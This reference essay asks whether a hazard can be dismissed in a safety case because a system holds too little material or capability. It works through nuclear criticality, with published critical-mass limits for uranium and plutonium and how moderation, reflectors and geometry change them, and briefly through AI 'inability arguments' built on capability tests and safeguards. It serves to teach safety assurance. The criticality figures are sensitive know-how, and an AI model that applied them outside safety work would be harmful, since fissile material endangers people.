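# Whether limits on material or capability can justify dismissing a hazard in a safety case

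## What it means to dismiss a hazard because a system is too limited

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and armed forces have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have begun to consider them for their most capable models. People writing a safety case sometimes dismiss a hazard because the system has too little material or capability to cause it. For example, a store may hold too little plutonium for a chain reaction, or an AI model may lack the skill that a given attack needs. Dismissing a hazard this way avoids unnecessary equipment and paperwork if the reasoning is sound, but leaves people exposed to a hazard without safeguards if it is wrong.

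### Safety cases and hazards

Many later writers borrow their definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56, which sets safety requirements for British defence contractors. The definition, reproduced in the UK Ministry of Defence's glossary entry *Safety Case*, requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument that a system is safe for a particular use in particular surroundings, so a case made for one use or setting does not carry over to another. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adopted the same definition for AI in 2024.

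An earlier issue of the standard, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), defines the related terms most fully. A hazard is a situation or state of a system that may lead to an accident. An accident is an unintended event that causes harm, and risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. So a worn brake cable is a hazard, and the crash that may follow is an accident. These terms fit AI a little awkwardly, because in many of the cases that worry people, somebody intends the harm and uses the model as a tool. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) still applies the framework both to models that help a user make biological weapons and to models that people can no longer control.

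Buhl and colleagues recount that safety cases spread after a run of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, assurance had mostly meant checking a design against fixed rules, and critics objected that a developer could follow the rules without thinking through how the system might hurt someone. A safety case has to address the outcome, and it starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe, so whoever wants to dismiss a hazard has the burden of proof.

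*Rationalising safety cases for naval systems* (Inge, Gardner and Brooking, 2024) reports the criticism that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because their authors take the top-level claim for granted and do not examine the argument beneath it. Dismissing a hazard makes this bias easy to fall into, because once authors accept the dismissal, they have no further reason to study the hazard.

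### Three claims about a hazard

A safety case can contain any of three different claims about a hazard: that it cannot arise, that it can arise but controls make it unlikely, or that it may arise but its consequences are tolerable. A control is any equipment, procedure or software safeguard that people rely on to prevent or limit an accident.

Reactor designers already distinguish accidents that are impossible from those that are only unlikely. Under guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), they must "practically eliminate" accident sequences that would lead to a large or early release of radioactivity and that nobody could reasonably mitigate. They can do this by making the sequences physically impossible or by showing with high confidence that they are extremely unlikely. *Practical elimination of accident situations for water cooled nuclear power reactors* (2020),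 from the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, puts physical impossibility first. Designers add provisions to make a situation extremely unlikely only if they cannot make it impossible. British defence contractors must similarly try to eliminate a hazard before they turn to engineered measures, and they turn to measures that depend on people last.

This preference makes sense because an impossible accident needs no valve to test and no operator to stay alert. But this also makes a false claim of impossibility unusually dangerous. For a simple accident sequence, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Use of Appendix A Risk Index Methodology* multiplies the yearly frequency of the initiating event by the probability that the control fails when called on. Suppose a dangerous event happens once in ten years and a control fails once in a hundred demands. The accident then happens about once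 in a thousand years. If the analysts were wrong about the event and it actually happens every year, the accident rate rises to once in a hundred years, but the control still stops 99 events out of 100. If the analysts had instead declared the event impossible and left the control out, and the event happened once in ten years, the accident would also happen once in ten years.

Nuclear engineers call the usual protection against such mistakes defence in depth. In a formulation the NRC cites, safety activities have "layers of overlapping provisions", so that when one fails another compensates or corrects. A dismissed hazard has no such layers, and analysts tend to drop it early. Under the 2007 defence standard, contractors identify credible hazards, estimate the risk of each, and then reduce the risks that are too high. If they judge a hazard not credible, they drop it before estimating its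 risk, so the later steps give them no chance to notice a mistake in that judgement.

The IAEA does not let reactor designers treat practical elimination as a substitute for mitigating severe accidents, and emergency preparedness is still needed even when the designer has shown an accident sequence to be impossible. A power reactor would therefore still have an emergency plan if an accident had been wrongly dismissed. But the reactor has other possible severe accidents that justify the plan. A small laboratory store, or an AI model that anyone can use over the internet, may have no others that would justify one.

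People can also easily confuse finding no hazard with showing that a particular hazard cannot arise. For simple naval equipment with no specific hazard identified, Inge and colleagues propose a very light safety argument, based on a declaration by qualified staff and evidence of good management. That may be proportionate for a batch of spare parts, but it would be a poor model for a plutonium store, where the hazard is already known and the question is whether the store has enough material to produce it.

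### The four premises of a bounded-capability argument

The second sort of argument, which we can call a bounded-capability argument, is that the hazard is not credible because the system has less of some quantity or ability than the harm requires. "Not credible" here means impossible, or so unlikely that the safety case need not provide safeguards against it, though regulators have more exact definitions. The argument seems to need four premises, which are a reconstruction of the reasoning and not the wording of any standard.

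1. **Threshold.** The harm needs at least an amount T of some material or ability, by every route that leads to it.
2. **Bound.** The system has at most an amount B, and B lies below T by more than the errors in the two figures could make up.
3. **Persistence.** Nothing foreseeable raises B or lowers T far enough to close the gap during the period that the safety case covers.
4. **Independence.** Threshold, bound and persistence all hold without the controls that the safety case would then omit.

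The margin is T − B. If T could be too high by e₁ and B too low by e₂, the margin has to exceed e₁ + e₂. The threshold and bound together rule out the harm today, and persistence extends that conclusion into the future. Independence supports the much stronger conclusion that we can do without safeguards.

For example, a householder keeps a 60-litre fish tank in a utility room with a watertight floor of 4 square metres. A 5-centimetre sill across the doorway separates this floor from a wooden one in the next room that water would ruin. At least 200 litres would have to escape for water to pass over the sill (4 m² × 0.05 m = 0.2 m³). If the tank shattered, its 60 litres would stand 1.5 centimetres deep. She concludes that a flood in the next room is not credible, so she does not install a floor drain or a leak alarm.

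Her margin is 140 litres, and ordinary errors do not threaten it. If the sill dips by a centimetre at one end, the threshold falls by 40 litres. If the tank holds 5 litres more than its label states, the bound rises by 5. She still has 95 litres in hand. What could undo her argument is of another kind:

- A pipe runs through a hole beneath the sill. Her sum for water going over the sill is still correct, but water can now reach the wooden floor by a route that needs far less than 200 litres. The threshold premise is false.
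- She fits solid cupboards that cover three quarters of the utility room floor. Escaping water now has only one square metre to spread over, and 50 litres will top the sill. Persistence has failed, although nobody has touched the tank.
- The tank refills itself from the mains, and a float valve shuts off the supply when it is full. The amount of water that can escape is then 60 litres only for as long as the valve works. If the glass cracks, the level drops, the valve opens as designed, and water keeps coming.

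The householder with the self-filling tank may still be fairly safe. She could fit a second shut-off or test the valve every month, but she would then be claiming that controls make a flood unlikely, and she would have to maintain those controls. She cannot skip precautions on the grounds that there is so little water, because only a precaution keeps the amount small.

The NRC distinguishes physical limits from limits that people enforce, using the example of how often a plant carries out a hazardous operation. Physical laws may fix the time it takes to fill a cylinder, and an analyst can rely on that figure without any specific control. A cap on the amount of material the plant may hold also limits the number of batches, but it works only if people enforce it, so the licence or the plant's procedures must control the inventory. Both figures might appear in the calculation as plain numbers,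 and a reader could not tell from the arithmetic which of them depends on people following rules.

### The nuclear and the AI versions

In the nuclear version, the quantity is the mass of fissile material, such as plutonium, and the harm is a criticality, an accidental chain reaction that can give people nearby a fatal dose of radiation. The threshold is the minimum critical mass, the smallest mass that can sustain the reaction under the most favourable conditions assumed. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) advises its inspectors in *Criticality Safety* (2024) that formal criticality analysis may be unnecessary if a process contains only a small fraction of this mass and no reasonably foreseeable mechanism could add much more. This advice combines the threshold with a bound on the quantity and a reason to expect the bound to persist. ONR still expects the operator to demonstrate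 explicitly that no safety measures are needed. An operator who keeps the mass below the critical value by restricting what comes in must also consider faults that bring in excess material and have robust measures against a build-up. In that case, the same threshold supports only a claim about controls, not a dismissal of the hazard.

The AI version is called an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model could not cause the harm even with its restrictions removed. Buhl and colleagues sketch one in which the developer names a set of capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the model crosses none of them. Because the model's abilities may grow after release, the developer includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for some additional training. Once the model outgrows the buffer, the developer must write a new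 safety case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that a case built this way would be sound. In 2024 AISI held that arguments from capability tests were enough for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because the models of the time lacked the necessary abilities. It added that much more capable models might call for other arguments. Its judgement about the 2024 models cannot be carried over to later ones without fresh evidence.

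### Why the kind of evidence matters

The argument needs all four premises to hold, so it is never more certain than its most doubtful premise. If someone is 99.9% sure of threshold, bound and independence but only 90% sure of persistence, she can be at most 90% sure that all four hold. The remaining 10% is not the probability of an accident, since a premise can fail without causing harm. Better scales would not raise that 90% limit, because they would improve only her estimate of the bound, which she hardly doubted anyway.

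The 2007 defence standard requires contractors to supply diverse evidence, so that a mistake in one item does not invalidate the overall safety argument. A bounded-capability argument needs this diversity within each premise. A physics calculation for the threshold, an inventory record for the bound and a site procedure for persistence are three kinds of evidence, but each supports only its own premise. If the inventory record is wrong, the calculation cannot make up for it. The standard also ties the amount of evidence for a safety measure to the amount of risk the measure removes. It does not apply that rule to dismissals, but by the same reasoning a dismissal would need a great deal of evidence, since it takes the place of every control that would otherwise have been provided.

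The evidence varies widely in quality. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) allows a safety case to draw on factual, historical, analytical, test and judgemental information. In the nuclear version, the threshold comes from physics and experiment, and the bound comes from a measurement. An engineer can estimate the errors in both and check whether the margin is wide enough. Persistence depends on factors that are harder to quantify, such as whether anyone has considered the ducts and drains where ONR warns that material may gather unnoticed.

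The AI sketch by Buhl and colleagues relies on softer evidence from the start. Experts set the red lines by consultation, so the threshold is a matter of judgement. The bound comes from capability tests and from outside testers who probe the model for weaknesses, but a test directly shows only what the model did on that occasion, and the premise is about the most it could do. The developer extrapolates trends to support the claim of persistence. Because neither the threshold nor the bound has a unit, it is hard to say how large the margin between them is, and harder still to say whether it exceeds their combined error.

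No measurement can settle the independence premise. Someone has to check what each figure supporting the other three premises depends on. The imaginary model in the same sketch has been trained to be harmless, and a second AI system monitors its users and flags suspected misuse. None of the sample items of evidence is specifically about whether the red-line results would hold if both safeguards were removed. If the model stayed below a red line only because its training made it refuse the task, the developer has evidence of a working control, and that control has to stay in the safety case.

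## Why too little fissile material cannot sustain a chain reaction

In the nuclear version of the bounded-capability argument, the threshold depends on how neutrons behave. In fission, a heavy nucleus such as uranium-235 or plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron and splits, releasing energy and usually two or three new neutrons. Each new neutron may split another nucleus, be absorbed without splitting one, or escape the material. A chain reaction continues only if enough of them split other nuclei.

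### Leakage and the multiplication factor

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. If a fission releases ν neutrons on average, and each has a probability q of causing a further fission, then k = νq. For uranium-235, ν is about 2.5, so k reaches 1 when about 40% of the neutrons cause a further fission.

Suppose 1,000 neutrons are loose in the material. If k is 0.9, the next generation has 900, and after fifty generations about 5 are left. If k is 1.1, there are about 117,000 after fifty generations, which take far less than a second. Engineers call a system subcritical when k is below 1, critical when it equals 1 and supercritical when it is above 1.

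In a small mass, k is low because a large share of the neutrons escape. Fission produces neutrons throughout the volume, but they leak out through the surface. Halving the radius of a sphere cuts its volume to an eighth but its surface area only to a quarter, so each cubic centimetre has twice as much surface to leak through. This gives k = k∞ × P, where k∞ is the value in an infinitely large body and P is the share of neutrons that do not leak. As the body shrinks, P falls, and at some size k drops below 1. The mass at which k equals 1 is the critical mass for that arrangement.

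Neutrons leak from the material whether or not any controls are in place, so the independence premise can hold here. But the critical mass can change greatly if the same material is arranged differently.

### What changes the critical mass

Most of the figures below come from *Guidance for Nuclear Criticality Safety*, a Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) document that reproduces limits from the American standard ANSI/ANS-8.1. These are subcritical limits, at which k stays below 1 under stated conditions, so the critical values lie somewhat beyond them.

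Moderation, the slowing of neutrons by collision, has the largest effect. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones. Hydrogen is a good moderator because its nucleus weighs nearly the same as a neutron, so a neutron can lose all its energy in one head-on collision. Water, oil, plastics and the human body all contain a lot of hydrogen. A solid piece of uranium metal enriched to 5% uranium-235 stays subcritical at any mass, but if the same uranium is dissolved in water, the limit can be as low as 1.64 kg of uranium-235.

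Too much water has the opposite effect, because it spreads the uranium out and absorbs neutrons. A uniform solution with less than 11.6 grams of uranium-235 per litre, or 7.3 grams of plutonium-239, is subcritical in a tank of any size. The danger is greatest at an intermediate concentration, which ONR warns inspectors varies with the shape of the vessel. A tank of dilute solution can therefore become dangerous if water evaporates or the dissolved material settles to the bottom.

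A reflector lowers the mass needed for criticality by sending escaping neutrons back. A bare sphere of uranium-235 metal goes critical at about 52 kg, but the published limit is only 20.1 kg when thick water surrounds it. Shape also affects how many neutrons escape, since a sphere has the least surface for its volume and a thin sheet has much more. A uranium-235 solution in a layer up to 4.4 cm thick, or in a cylinder up to 13.7 cm across, stays subcritical however much there is. ONR prefers this kind of protection, but it works only while the solution stays in the vessel.

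Packing the material more densely lowers its critical mass because the nuclei are closer together. For a bare body, the critical mass varies as one over the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter. The effect is weaker when water surrounds the material, because the water does not get denser too. CNSC's limit for dry uranium-235 dioxide is 32.3 kg at full density and 88 kg at half density, a factor of 2.7. Loose powder is not always safer, however, because it has more room for water between the grains.

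The limit also depends on the mixture of isotopes. For uranium in a fluoride solution, it falls from 8.00 kg of uranium-235 at 2% enrichment to 1.07 kg at 10%, because less uranium-238 is present to absorb neutrons. Plutonium-240 absorbs neutrons and makes plutonium safer, whereas plutonium-241 is usually more reactive than plutonium-239. The plutonium limits therefore apply to a mixture only if it contains more plutonium-240 than plutonium-241.

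Operators can also add absorbers such as boron or cadmium, which capture neutrons without fission. Absorbers raise the critical mass, but an operator who counts on them is relying on a control, because someone has to make sure they stay in place and remain effective.

Neutrons that leak from one container may enter the next, so two subcritical containers can become critical together. GNF-A's *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (2019), a chapter of a US fuel manufacturer's licence, allows analysts to treat two accumulations as isolated if the equivalent of 12 inches of water separates them. With only air between them, the gap must be at least 12 feet, and more if the accumulations are very large.

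Finally, the material may be unevenly mixed. At low enrichment, pellets in water can be more reactive than fine powder, because neutrons slow down in the water between the pellets, where there is no uranium-238 to capture them. At 5% enrichment, GNF-A's permitted batch is 15% smaller for pellets than for powder. ONR advises care in assuming either an even or an uneven mixture, because the worse case depends on factors such as enrichment, particle size and geometry.

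### The published limits and their conditions

The single-parameter limits let an operator control one quantity, such as mass, and leave most others free. CNSC reproduces the following mass limits.

| Form of the material | Uranium-235 | Plutonium-239 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform solution in water | 0.76 kg (as fluoride) | 0.48 kg (as nitrate) | The solution stays uniform and does not pass saturation |
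| Mixture with water that may be uneven | 0.70 kg | 0.45 kg | None on mixing or chemical compound |
| Metal | 20.1 kg | 5.0 kg | One piece without hollows, or several with no moderator between them |
| Dry dioxide at full density | 32.3 kg | 10.2 kg | As for metal, with at most 1.5% water by weight and no density above the stated maximum |

Every figure also applies only if the surroundings raise k no more than a close-fitting layer of water of unlimited thickness would. For plutonium, the metal limit is more than ten times the solution limit, and for uranium-235 it is 26 times. A store with 4 kg of plutonium metal is within the limit if the metal stays dry and solid. If the metal could corrode into powder and get wet, the limit is 0.45 kg, and the store holds about nine times that.

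The low figures in the second row are the natural starting point for a dismissal because they depend least on anyone keeping the material in a particular state. Even these figures do not cover operating mistakes. CNSC requires an additional administrative margin when operators use the limits, and process specifications must allow for measurement uncertainty and for accidentally exceeding the limit.

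### How experiments validate the calculations

Most limits come from calculation, because a store can't safely be tested by adding plutonium until it goes critical. The calculations are credible because analysts can check them against many critical experiments, which are assemblies that researchers have brought to k = 1 under controlled conditions. If a computer model of an exactly critical assembly gives k = 0.994, the result is too low by 0.006, an error in the dangerous direction. The bias is this systematic difference, estimated over many experiments.

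The CNSC does not accept a comparison between two programs as validation. The two programs may share faulty nuclear data, in which case their agreement would prove little. Where no experiments exist, an analyst cannot establish the bias and so cannot meet the requirement.

Experiments now support many limits indirectly, through calculations. According to the *Nuclear Safety Guide* (Thomas, 1978), its 1956 and 1961 editions were based firmly on experimental evidence and were deliberately conservative. By 1978, validated calculations could extend the experimental data and sometimes replace them. The new edition omitted much of the earlier safety margin, so specialists had to add safety factors suited to what could go wrong in their own plant.

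The final allowance for error is a subtraction. At GNF-A, analysts set an upper subcritical limit (USL), the highest value of k they will accept from a calculation:

USL = 1 + bias − bias uncertainty − minimum margin of subcriticality

If the bias is −0.006 and the uncertainty is 0.010 (both invented for illustration), the plant's minimum margin of 0.03 gives a limit of 0.954. The programs follow randomly sampled neutrons, so each result also has a statistical error, σ, and k + 3σ must not exceed the limit. If σ is 0.001, the calculated k can be at most 0.951. When a program tends to overestimate k, the analysts set the bias to zero rather than raise the limit.

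The number of experiments matters too. Under another US plant's licence chapter of the same name, *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (2018), the analysts' preferred method starts from the lowest k that the program gives for any of n critical experiments. The confidence that at least 95% of comparable results would be higher than this k is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is just over 95% with 59 experiments but only 64% with 20. The analysts include a separate margin for how much experimental data they have.

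A plant may also handle material unlike anything in the experiments. GNF-A lets its analysts extend the trend in the bias slightly beyond the tested range, provided the underlying physics does not change much. If the bias is changing quickly near the edge of that range, they should add margin or find more experiments.

The minimum margin of subcriticality covers errors that nobody has identified, and experiments cannot determine its size. In a 2006 Federal Register notice, NRC staff acknowledged that there had been almost no guidance on how to choose it. Choosing it therefore takes judgement even here, but the disputed allowance is only a few hundredths of k, and the bias it accompanies has been measured.

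### From one container to many

GNF-A lists a "safe batch" of 18.58 kg for uranium dioxide powder enriched to 5% and evenly mixed with water. This is 45% of the calculated minimum critical mass, which is therefore about 41.3 kg of powder (18.58 ÷ 0.45), containing roughly 1.8 kg of uranium-235. Suppose a store keeps powder of this enrichment in containers that should each hold 4 kg.

| Situation | Powder that could come together | Share of 41.3 kg |
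|---|---|---|
| One container, filled correctly | 4 kg | 10% |
| One container, filled twice by mistake | 8 kg | 19% |
| Five such double-filled containers | 40 kg | 97% |
| Six such double-filled containers | 48 kg | 116% |

The hazard is easy to dismiss for one container because the margin is about 37 kg, and no plausible weighing error is that large. Filling the container twice by mistake, which engineers call double-batching, still leaves a margin of about 33 kg, so the hazard can be dismissed in that case too.

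The argument fails when containers can come together. By arithmetic alone, it fails at the sixth double-filled container, but it is already too weak at the fifth, where the margin is 1.3 kg, or 3% of the threshold. The NRC advises that a safety margin should be several times larger than the expected variation or uncertainty. If the containers held pellets instead, the threshold would be 15.80 ÷ 0.45, or about 35.1 kg, and five containers would exceed it.

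Forty-eight kilograms would probably not go critical on the shelf, because dry powder in separate cans is far from the worst arrangement, which has the right amount of water mixed through the powder and more water all around. But the operator can no longer argue that there is too little uranium to sustain a chain reaction. The store is now safe because the powder is dry, the cans stand apart, or someone limits how many there are, and the safety case must show why any condition it relies on will continue to hold.

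The threshold has to be compared with everything that could foreseeably end up in one place, not just the contents of one container. That includes material in the next room if people may bring it over. If the whole site had only two such containers and no way to get more, the hazard could still be dismissed even with both double-filled, since 16 kg is 39% of the minimum. Fissile material has accumulated in less obvious places than shelves.

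GNF-A's licence applies the 45% limit where double-batching is credible. Two batches at 45% make 90% of the minimum critical mass, which is still subcritical, but a third would bring the total to 135%. The limit is therefore meant to protect against one duplicated batch, with a 10% margin, rather than to justify dismissing the hazard.

The limit of 45% of the critical mass is a commitment in one company's licence, and other rules set other percentages. Where operators do not calculate k and the standard mass limits do not apply, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission asks for a margin of at least 20% of the critical mass, even under credible abnormal conditions. A batch that someone might double would have to stay below 40% of the critical mass to keep that margin. Under either limit, people have to keep the batches small and apart, so a container filled to 45% is part of a controlled process,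 consistent with the double contingency principle.

### Materials more effective than water

"Minimum critical mass" usually means the smallest critical mass with ordinary water as moderator and reflector, because water is the substance most often found around fissile material. The critical mass can be smaller with other materials, so the word "minimum" is easy to misread.

Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, and no amount of it can sustain a chain reaction with ordinary water. A large enough amount can do so with graphite as the moderator, as it did in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. CNSC lets a site hold an unlimited quantity of natural uranium without criticality requirements if the site has no other fissionable material and no significant quantities of graphite, heavy water or beryllium.

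Reflectors can also greatly reduce the critical mass. For uranium enriched to just under 20%, a bare metal sphere needs more than 780 kg to go critical, but a 15 cm layer of beryllium lowers that to about 144 kg. CNSC warns that thick wood, concrete or steel may be better reflectors than water, so a store with concrete walls may already fall outside the conditions of the published limits.

This affects the persistence premise as much as the threshold. Moving graphite blocks into a uranium store lowers the threshold without changing the uranium, so an inventory of fissile material would not reveal the change. ONR therefore expects a safety case to consider every moderating and reflecting material that may reasonably be present, including whatever firefighters might use.

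### Whether worst-case assumptions are too strict

A standard criticality analysis often assumes the most fissile material, the ideal amount of moderator, a full reflector and no absorbers, all at once. Real containers hardly ever combine these conditions. CNSC describes the single-parameter limits as "inconveniently and uneconomically small" for many purposes, and ONR acknowledges that traditional assessments can lead to very conservative limits for long-term waste storage. Smaller limits presumably also mean more waste packages, and so a higher total radiation dose for the workers who prepare them. ONR suggests weighing the dose from preparing packages against the risk of an unplanned criticality.

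Anyone who assumes less than the worst case needs a reason why the worst case will not happen. The NRC advises assuming the worst credible value for any parameter that the operator does not control. An operator can raise the mass limit by also controlling another parameter. For uranium in a fluoride solution, holding enrichment to 5% raises the limit from 0.76 kg to 1.64 kg of uranium-235, but the operator must then control both mass and enrichment.

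A 2020 proposal is to assign a probability to each conservative assumption and treat any combination with a probability below one in a million per year as incredible. Suppose water enters a store once in a hundred years, the chance that the powder has collected in one place at the time is one in a thousand, and the chance that the mixture is then close enough to the worst case is one in twenty. If these events are independent, the combination happens about once in two million years, so we could call it incredible.

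But a flood may knock over the shelves and wash the powder into a sump. If half of all floods do this, the probability that the powder has collected when a flood occurs rises from one in a thousand to one in two. The combination then happens about once in four thousand years, 500 times as often. A low result from multiplying the probabilities is reassuring only if the analyst has accounted for how one event can cause another.

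The objection to worst-case assumptions is still fair, and some of these assumptions can be dropped without weakening the case for dismissing a hazard. If experiments show that a compound cannot exceed a certain density, the safety case need not assume a higher one, and the NRC accepts that a maximum density may need no specific control. A low probability of water is different if it depends on a sound roof and a rule against hoses, because both are controls.

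## When nuclear standards let a criticality be called not credible

Physics determines the critical mass, but someone must still judge whether a plant's stock is far enough below it and will stay there. Regulators have made this judgement for many kinds of plant, and their guidance shows which dismissals experienced specialists consider sound. British and American regulators accept much the same kind of argument, though the Americans are far more explicit about what the argument may not depend on.

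### The British test

Under the British test, an operator may not need formal analysis if the stock is a small fraction of the minimum critical mass and nothing foreseeable could add much more. The test comes from paragraph 4.4 of Revision 7 of NS-TAST-GD-041, the criticality guide that ONR writes for its inspectors. Issue 8, which replaced Revision 7 in January 2024, has the same wording under a new paragraph number.

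ONR gives no figure for a "small fraction". Its principles also call for safety measures wherever a "significant amount" of fissile material may be present, again without a figure. Ten grams is about 2% of the 0.45 kg limit for plutonium in an uneven mixture with water, and 200 grams is 44%. Most inspectors would presumably call 10 grams a small fraction and 200 grams a significant amount, but they would have to use their judgement at 60 grams, which is 13%.

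The operator also has to compare the stock with the minimum critical mass of what ONR calls the "relevant fissile isotope". The guide warns that some exotic isotopes have relatively low minimum critical masses. An operator who treats them as plutonium-239 must show that this is cautious enough. The stock figure also has to allow for accounting errors and for material that has built up unnoticed, for example in a glovebox.

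Some operators make the same kind of argument about the moderator. They accept that there is enough fissile material for a criticality but argue that there is too little water, oil or plastic to slow the neutrons. ONR tells inspectors that this may be acceptable if the operator substantiates it, for example by showing adequate control of moderating materials and an adequate margin for any excess. If a store of plutonium powder is safe only while it stays dry, the safety case may be excellent, but it depends on controls to keep oil and fire hoses away from the powder.

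ONR advises only that inspectors "may seek further evidence" when an operator claims a fault is "incredible", which is mild given how much the operator gains from such a claim. ONR's surrounding advice is more demanding in that operators should look for human errors as well as equipment faults. Human error caused most past criticality incidents, so an operator who calls a fault incredible because staff have instructions to prevent it has overlooked the most common cause.

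A small change in Issue 8 makes the judgement of credibility slightly more important. In one passage of Revision 7, ONR said its principles required design basis analysis for all faults. This analysis tests whether safety measures can cope with a given fault. The corresponding passage in Issue 8 refers to credible faults instead. ONR may only have been tidying the text, since Revision 7 already mentioned credible initiating events elsewhere. Either way, once an operator has persuaded an inspector that a fault is incredible, design basis analysis, the main method of checking the plant's protection, no longer applies to it.

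### The American test

A US federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 70.61 Performance requirements*, requires fuel plant licensees to make each "credible" high-consequence event highly unlikely or reduce its consequences. High-consequence events include those that give a worker a radiation dose of 1 sievert or more, and the NRC includes unshielded criticality accidents in this class. Every process must also stay subcritical under normal and credible abnormal conditions. The licensee must designate each control needed to meet these requirements as an "item relied on for safety" and keep it available and reliable.

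An event that is not credible needs no designated controls at all, so a great deal depends on the word. Applicants for a licence write their own definition of "credible", and NRC staff decide whether to accept it. In the review plan for these applications, the NRC's *NUREG-1520, Revision 2* (2015), the staff may accept any of three definitions of an event that is not credible:

1. An external event, such as an earthquake, that a conservative estimate puts at less than once in a million years.
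2. A process deviation that would take many unlikely events or errors, for which there is no reason or motive.
3. A process deviation that physical laws make impossible or extremely unlikely, according to a convincing argument that does not depend on anything the facility's own controls or management measures maintain.

The first definition is stricter than the NRC's guideline for "highly unlikely", which is less than once in 100,000 years for each possible accident. The NRC derived that guideline from its goal of no accidental criticalities, which it took to mean, within a factor of ten, fewer than one across the whole industry every 100 years. Together, the two figures imply about 1,000 possible accidents (0.01 ÷ 0.00001). Both the definition and the guideline apply to single events. If a licensee dismissed ten external events that each happened just under once in a million years, one of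 the ten would happen about once in 100,000 years.

Under the second definition, analysts must consider a wide range of motives short of an intent to cause harm. A worker who combines two batches to finish a shift early has a motive, so the analyst cannot treat the error as inexplicable. Analysts must also allow for untrained staff who know nothing about safe procedures. They cannot call a sequence of events "not credible" if it has happened at any fuel cycle facility.

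A bounded-capability argument fits most naturally under the third definition. NRC staff papers from 2005 quote an earlier version in which the deviation had to be "unquestionably extremely unlikely". By 2015 the NRC had dropped "unquestionably", which leaves slightly more room for judgement. But it also cautions that, without any designated controls, applicants can typically show that an event is not credible only if it is an external event known to be extremely unlikely. NRC staff therefore seem to expect that applicants will rarely succeed in dismissing events that start inside the plant.

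An accident may also be too likely to dismiss but still need no designated controls, because the external event that would start it is so rare that the accident already counts as highly unlikely. The accident stays in the analysis because the applicant must supply the information that supports this classification.

### Why the argument cannot rest on the plant's own controls

The NRC warns that using "not credible" as an exemption from controls "raises a danger of circular reasoning". Suppose an operator argues that a criticality in a wide tray of uranium solution is not credible because an overflow pipe keeps the solution below 4.4 cm, the subcritical limit for a layer. The tray would then need no designated controls, so nobody would have to inspect the pipe, and a maintenance crew could cap it without a safety review. But the operator's argument holds only while the pipe is maintained,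 which the exemption no longer requires.

The NRC's rule prevents this circular reasoning. An applicant may not rely on a feature to call an event not credible if the feature could credibly fail or a change to the plant could make it ineffective. The applicant must designate and maintain such a feature. The rule covers passive features as well as valves and alarms, since the NRC says an operator may have to designate the dimensions, shape, capacity or composition of equipment. It would cover the tray itself, because somebody could replace it with a deeper one.

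Some facts that a safety case relies on will stay true without any action to maintain them. *Qualitative Criteria for Evaluation of Likelihood*, a February 2005 draft by NRC staff, separates assumptions that may change over a facility's lifetime from those that will not. The table applies this distinction to the staff's examples.

| What the argument relies on | What could change it | What the operator has to do |
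|---|---|---|
| Liquids flow downwards | Nothing | Possibly nothing |
| A material has a maximum density | Nothing, if the material stays the same | Possibly nothing |
| An external accident is rare | New surroundings, such as a railway spur beside the plant | Re-examine the estimate if a change is likely |
| A process holds a limited amount of material | Deliveries, transfers or a new way of working | Put measures in place to keep the amount within the limit |

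The last row complicates arguments from small mass. The NRC lets an applicant exclude a hazard for a whole facility by showing that the credible inventories on site could not cause serious enough consequences. But if the applicant controls those inventories, the maximum inventory becomes an item relied on for safety. The applicant can then omit detailed analysis of the hazard, and any equipment that analysis might have shown to be necessary, but must keep the inventory limit as a control.

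Suppose a laboratory has 10 grams of plutonium, no process that would use more and no supplier who would send more. Under ONR's test, the laboratory could probably dismiss the hazard, because no foreseeable mechanism would bring the stock near 0.45 kg. Under the American approach, if the argument relied on a 10-gram limit that the laboratory enforced, the limit would become a designated control. To avoid this, the laboratory would have to show that it could not credibly acquire enough plutonium for a criticality even if all its purchasing rules failed. The practical difference may be small, since a laboratory would keep records of its plutonium anyway. But the American approach makes someone responsible for noticing if the laboratory starts a new project and orders another 500 grams.

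The NRC also makes it easier to check the hazards an applicant has dismissed. Applicants must list every hazard that could have serious consequences, even if later analysis rules it out, because reviewers could not otherwise tell whether the list was complete. They must also justify each decision that an event is not credible. During site visits, reviewers choose a small sample of the accidents that the applicant dismissed or judged to have minor consequences, and evaluate them independently.

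### Double contingency

When a criticality is credible, operators usually protect against it by following the double contingency principle, under which a criticality must require at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in conditions. The American standard ANSI/ANS-8.1 recommends the principle, but requires that processes stay subcritical under credible abnormal conditions. Federal rules require new US fuel facilities to follow double contingency, and ONR expects operators to demonstrate it clearly where practicable.

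Suppose a store of dry uranium powder could go critical only if someone put too much powder in a container and water then got in. The NRC's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle* (2005), another staff paper, explains what each word in the rule would demand of this store:

- **Unlikely.** Overfilling and flooding should each happen rarely, or never, in the life of the facility. ONR is slightly more exact and does not count a change as unlikely if people could foresee it more than once in a 50-year plant lifetime.
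- **Independent.** Neither change may cause the other or make it more likely, and no single event may credibly cause both. If the operator relied on one set of scales to limit both the powder and the water in a container, a fault in the scales could defeat both limits.
- **Concurrent.** The two changes need not happen at the same moment. An overfilled container remains dangerous until someone finds it, so water that arrives months later still counts as concurrent.

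The rule concerns the number of changes in conditions, not the number of controls. Preventing a single change may take several controls, and the operator also needs protection against any other way the store could go critical.

The longer the first change goes unnoticed, the more likely the second is to coincide with it. If overfilling and flooding each happen once in 50 years, and an overfilled container goes unnoticed for a year, the two coincide about once in 2,500 years (1/50 × 1/50 × 1). If staff find the container within a week, the two coincide about once in 130,000 years. ONR therefore advises care with changes that may stay hidden for a long time, such as a double-filled container in a long-term store.

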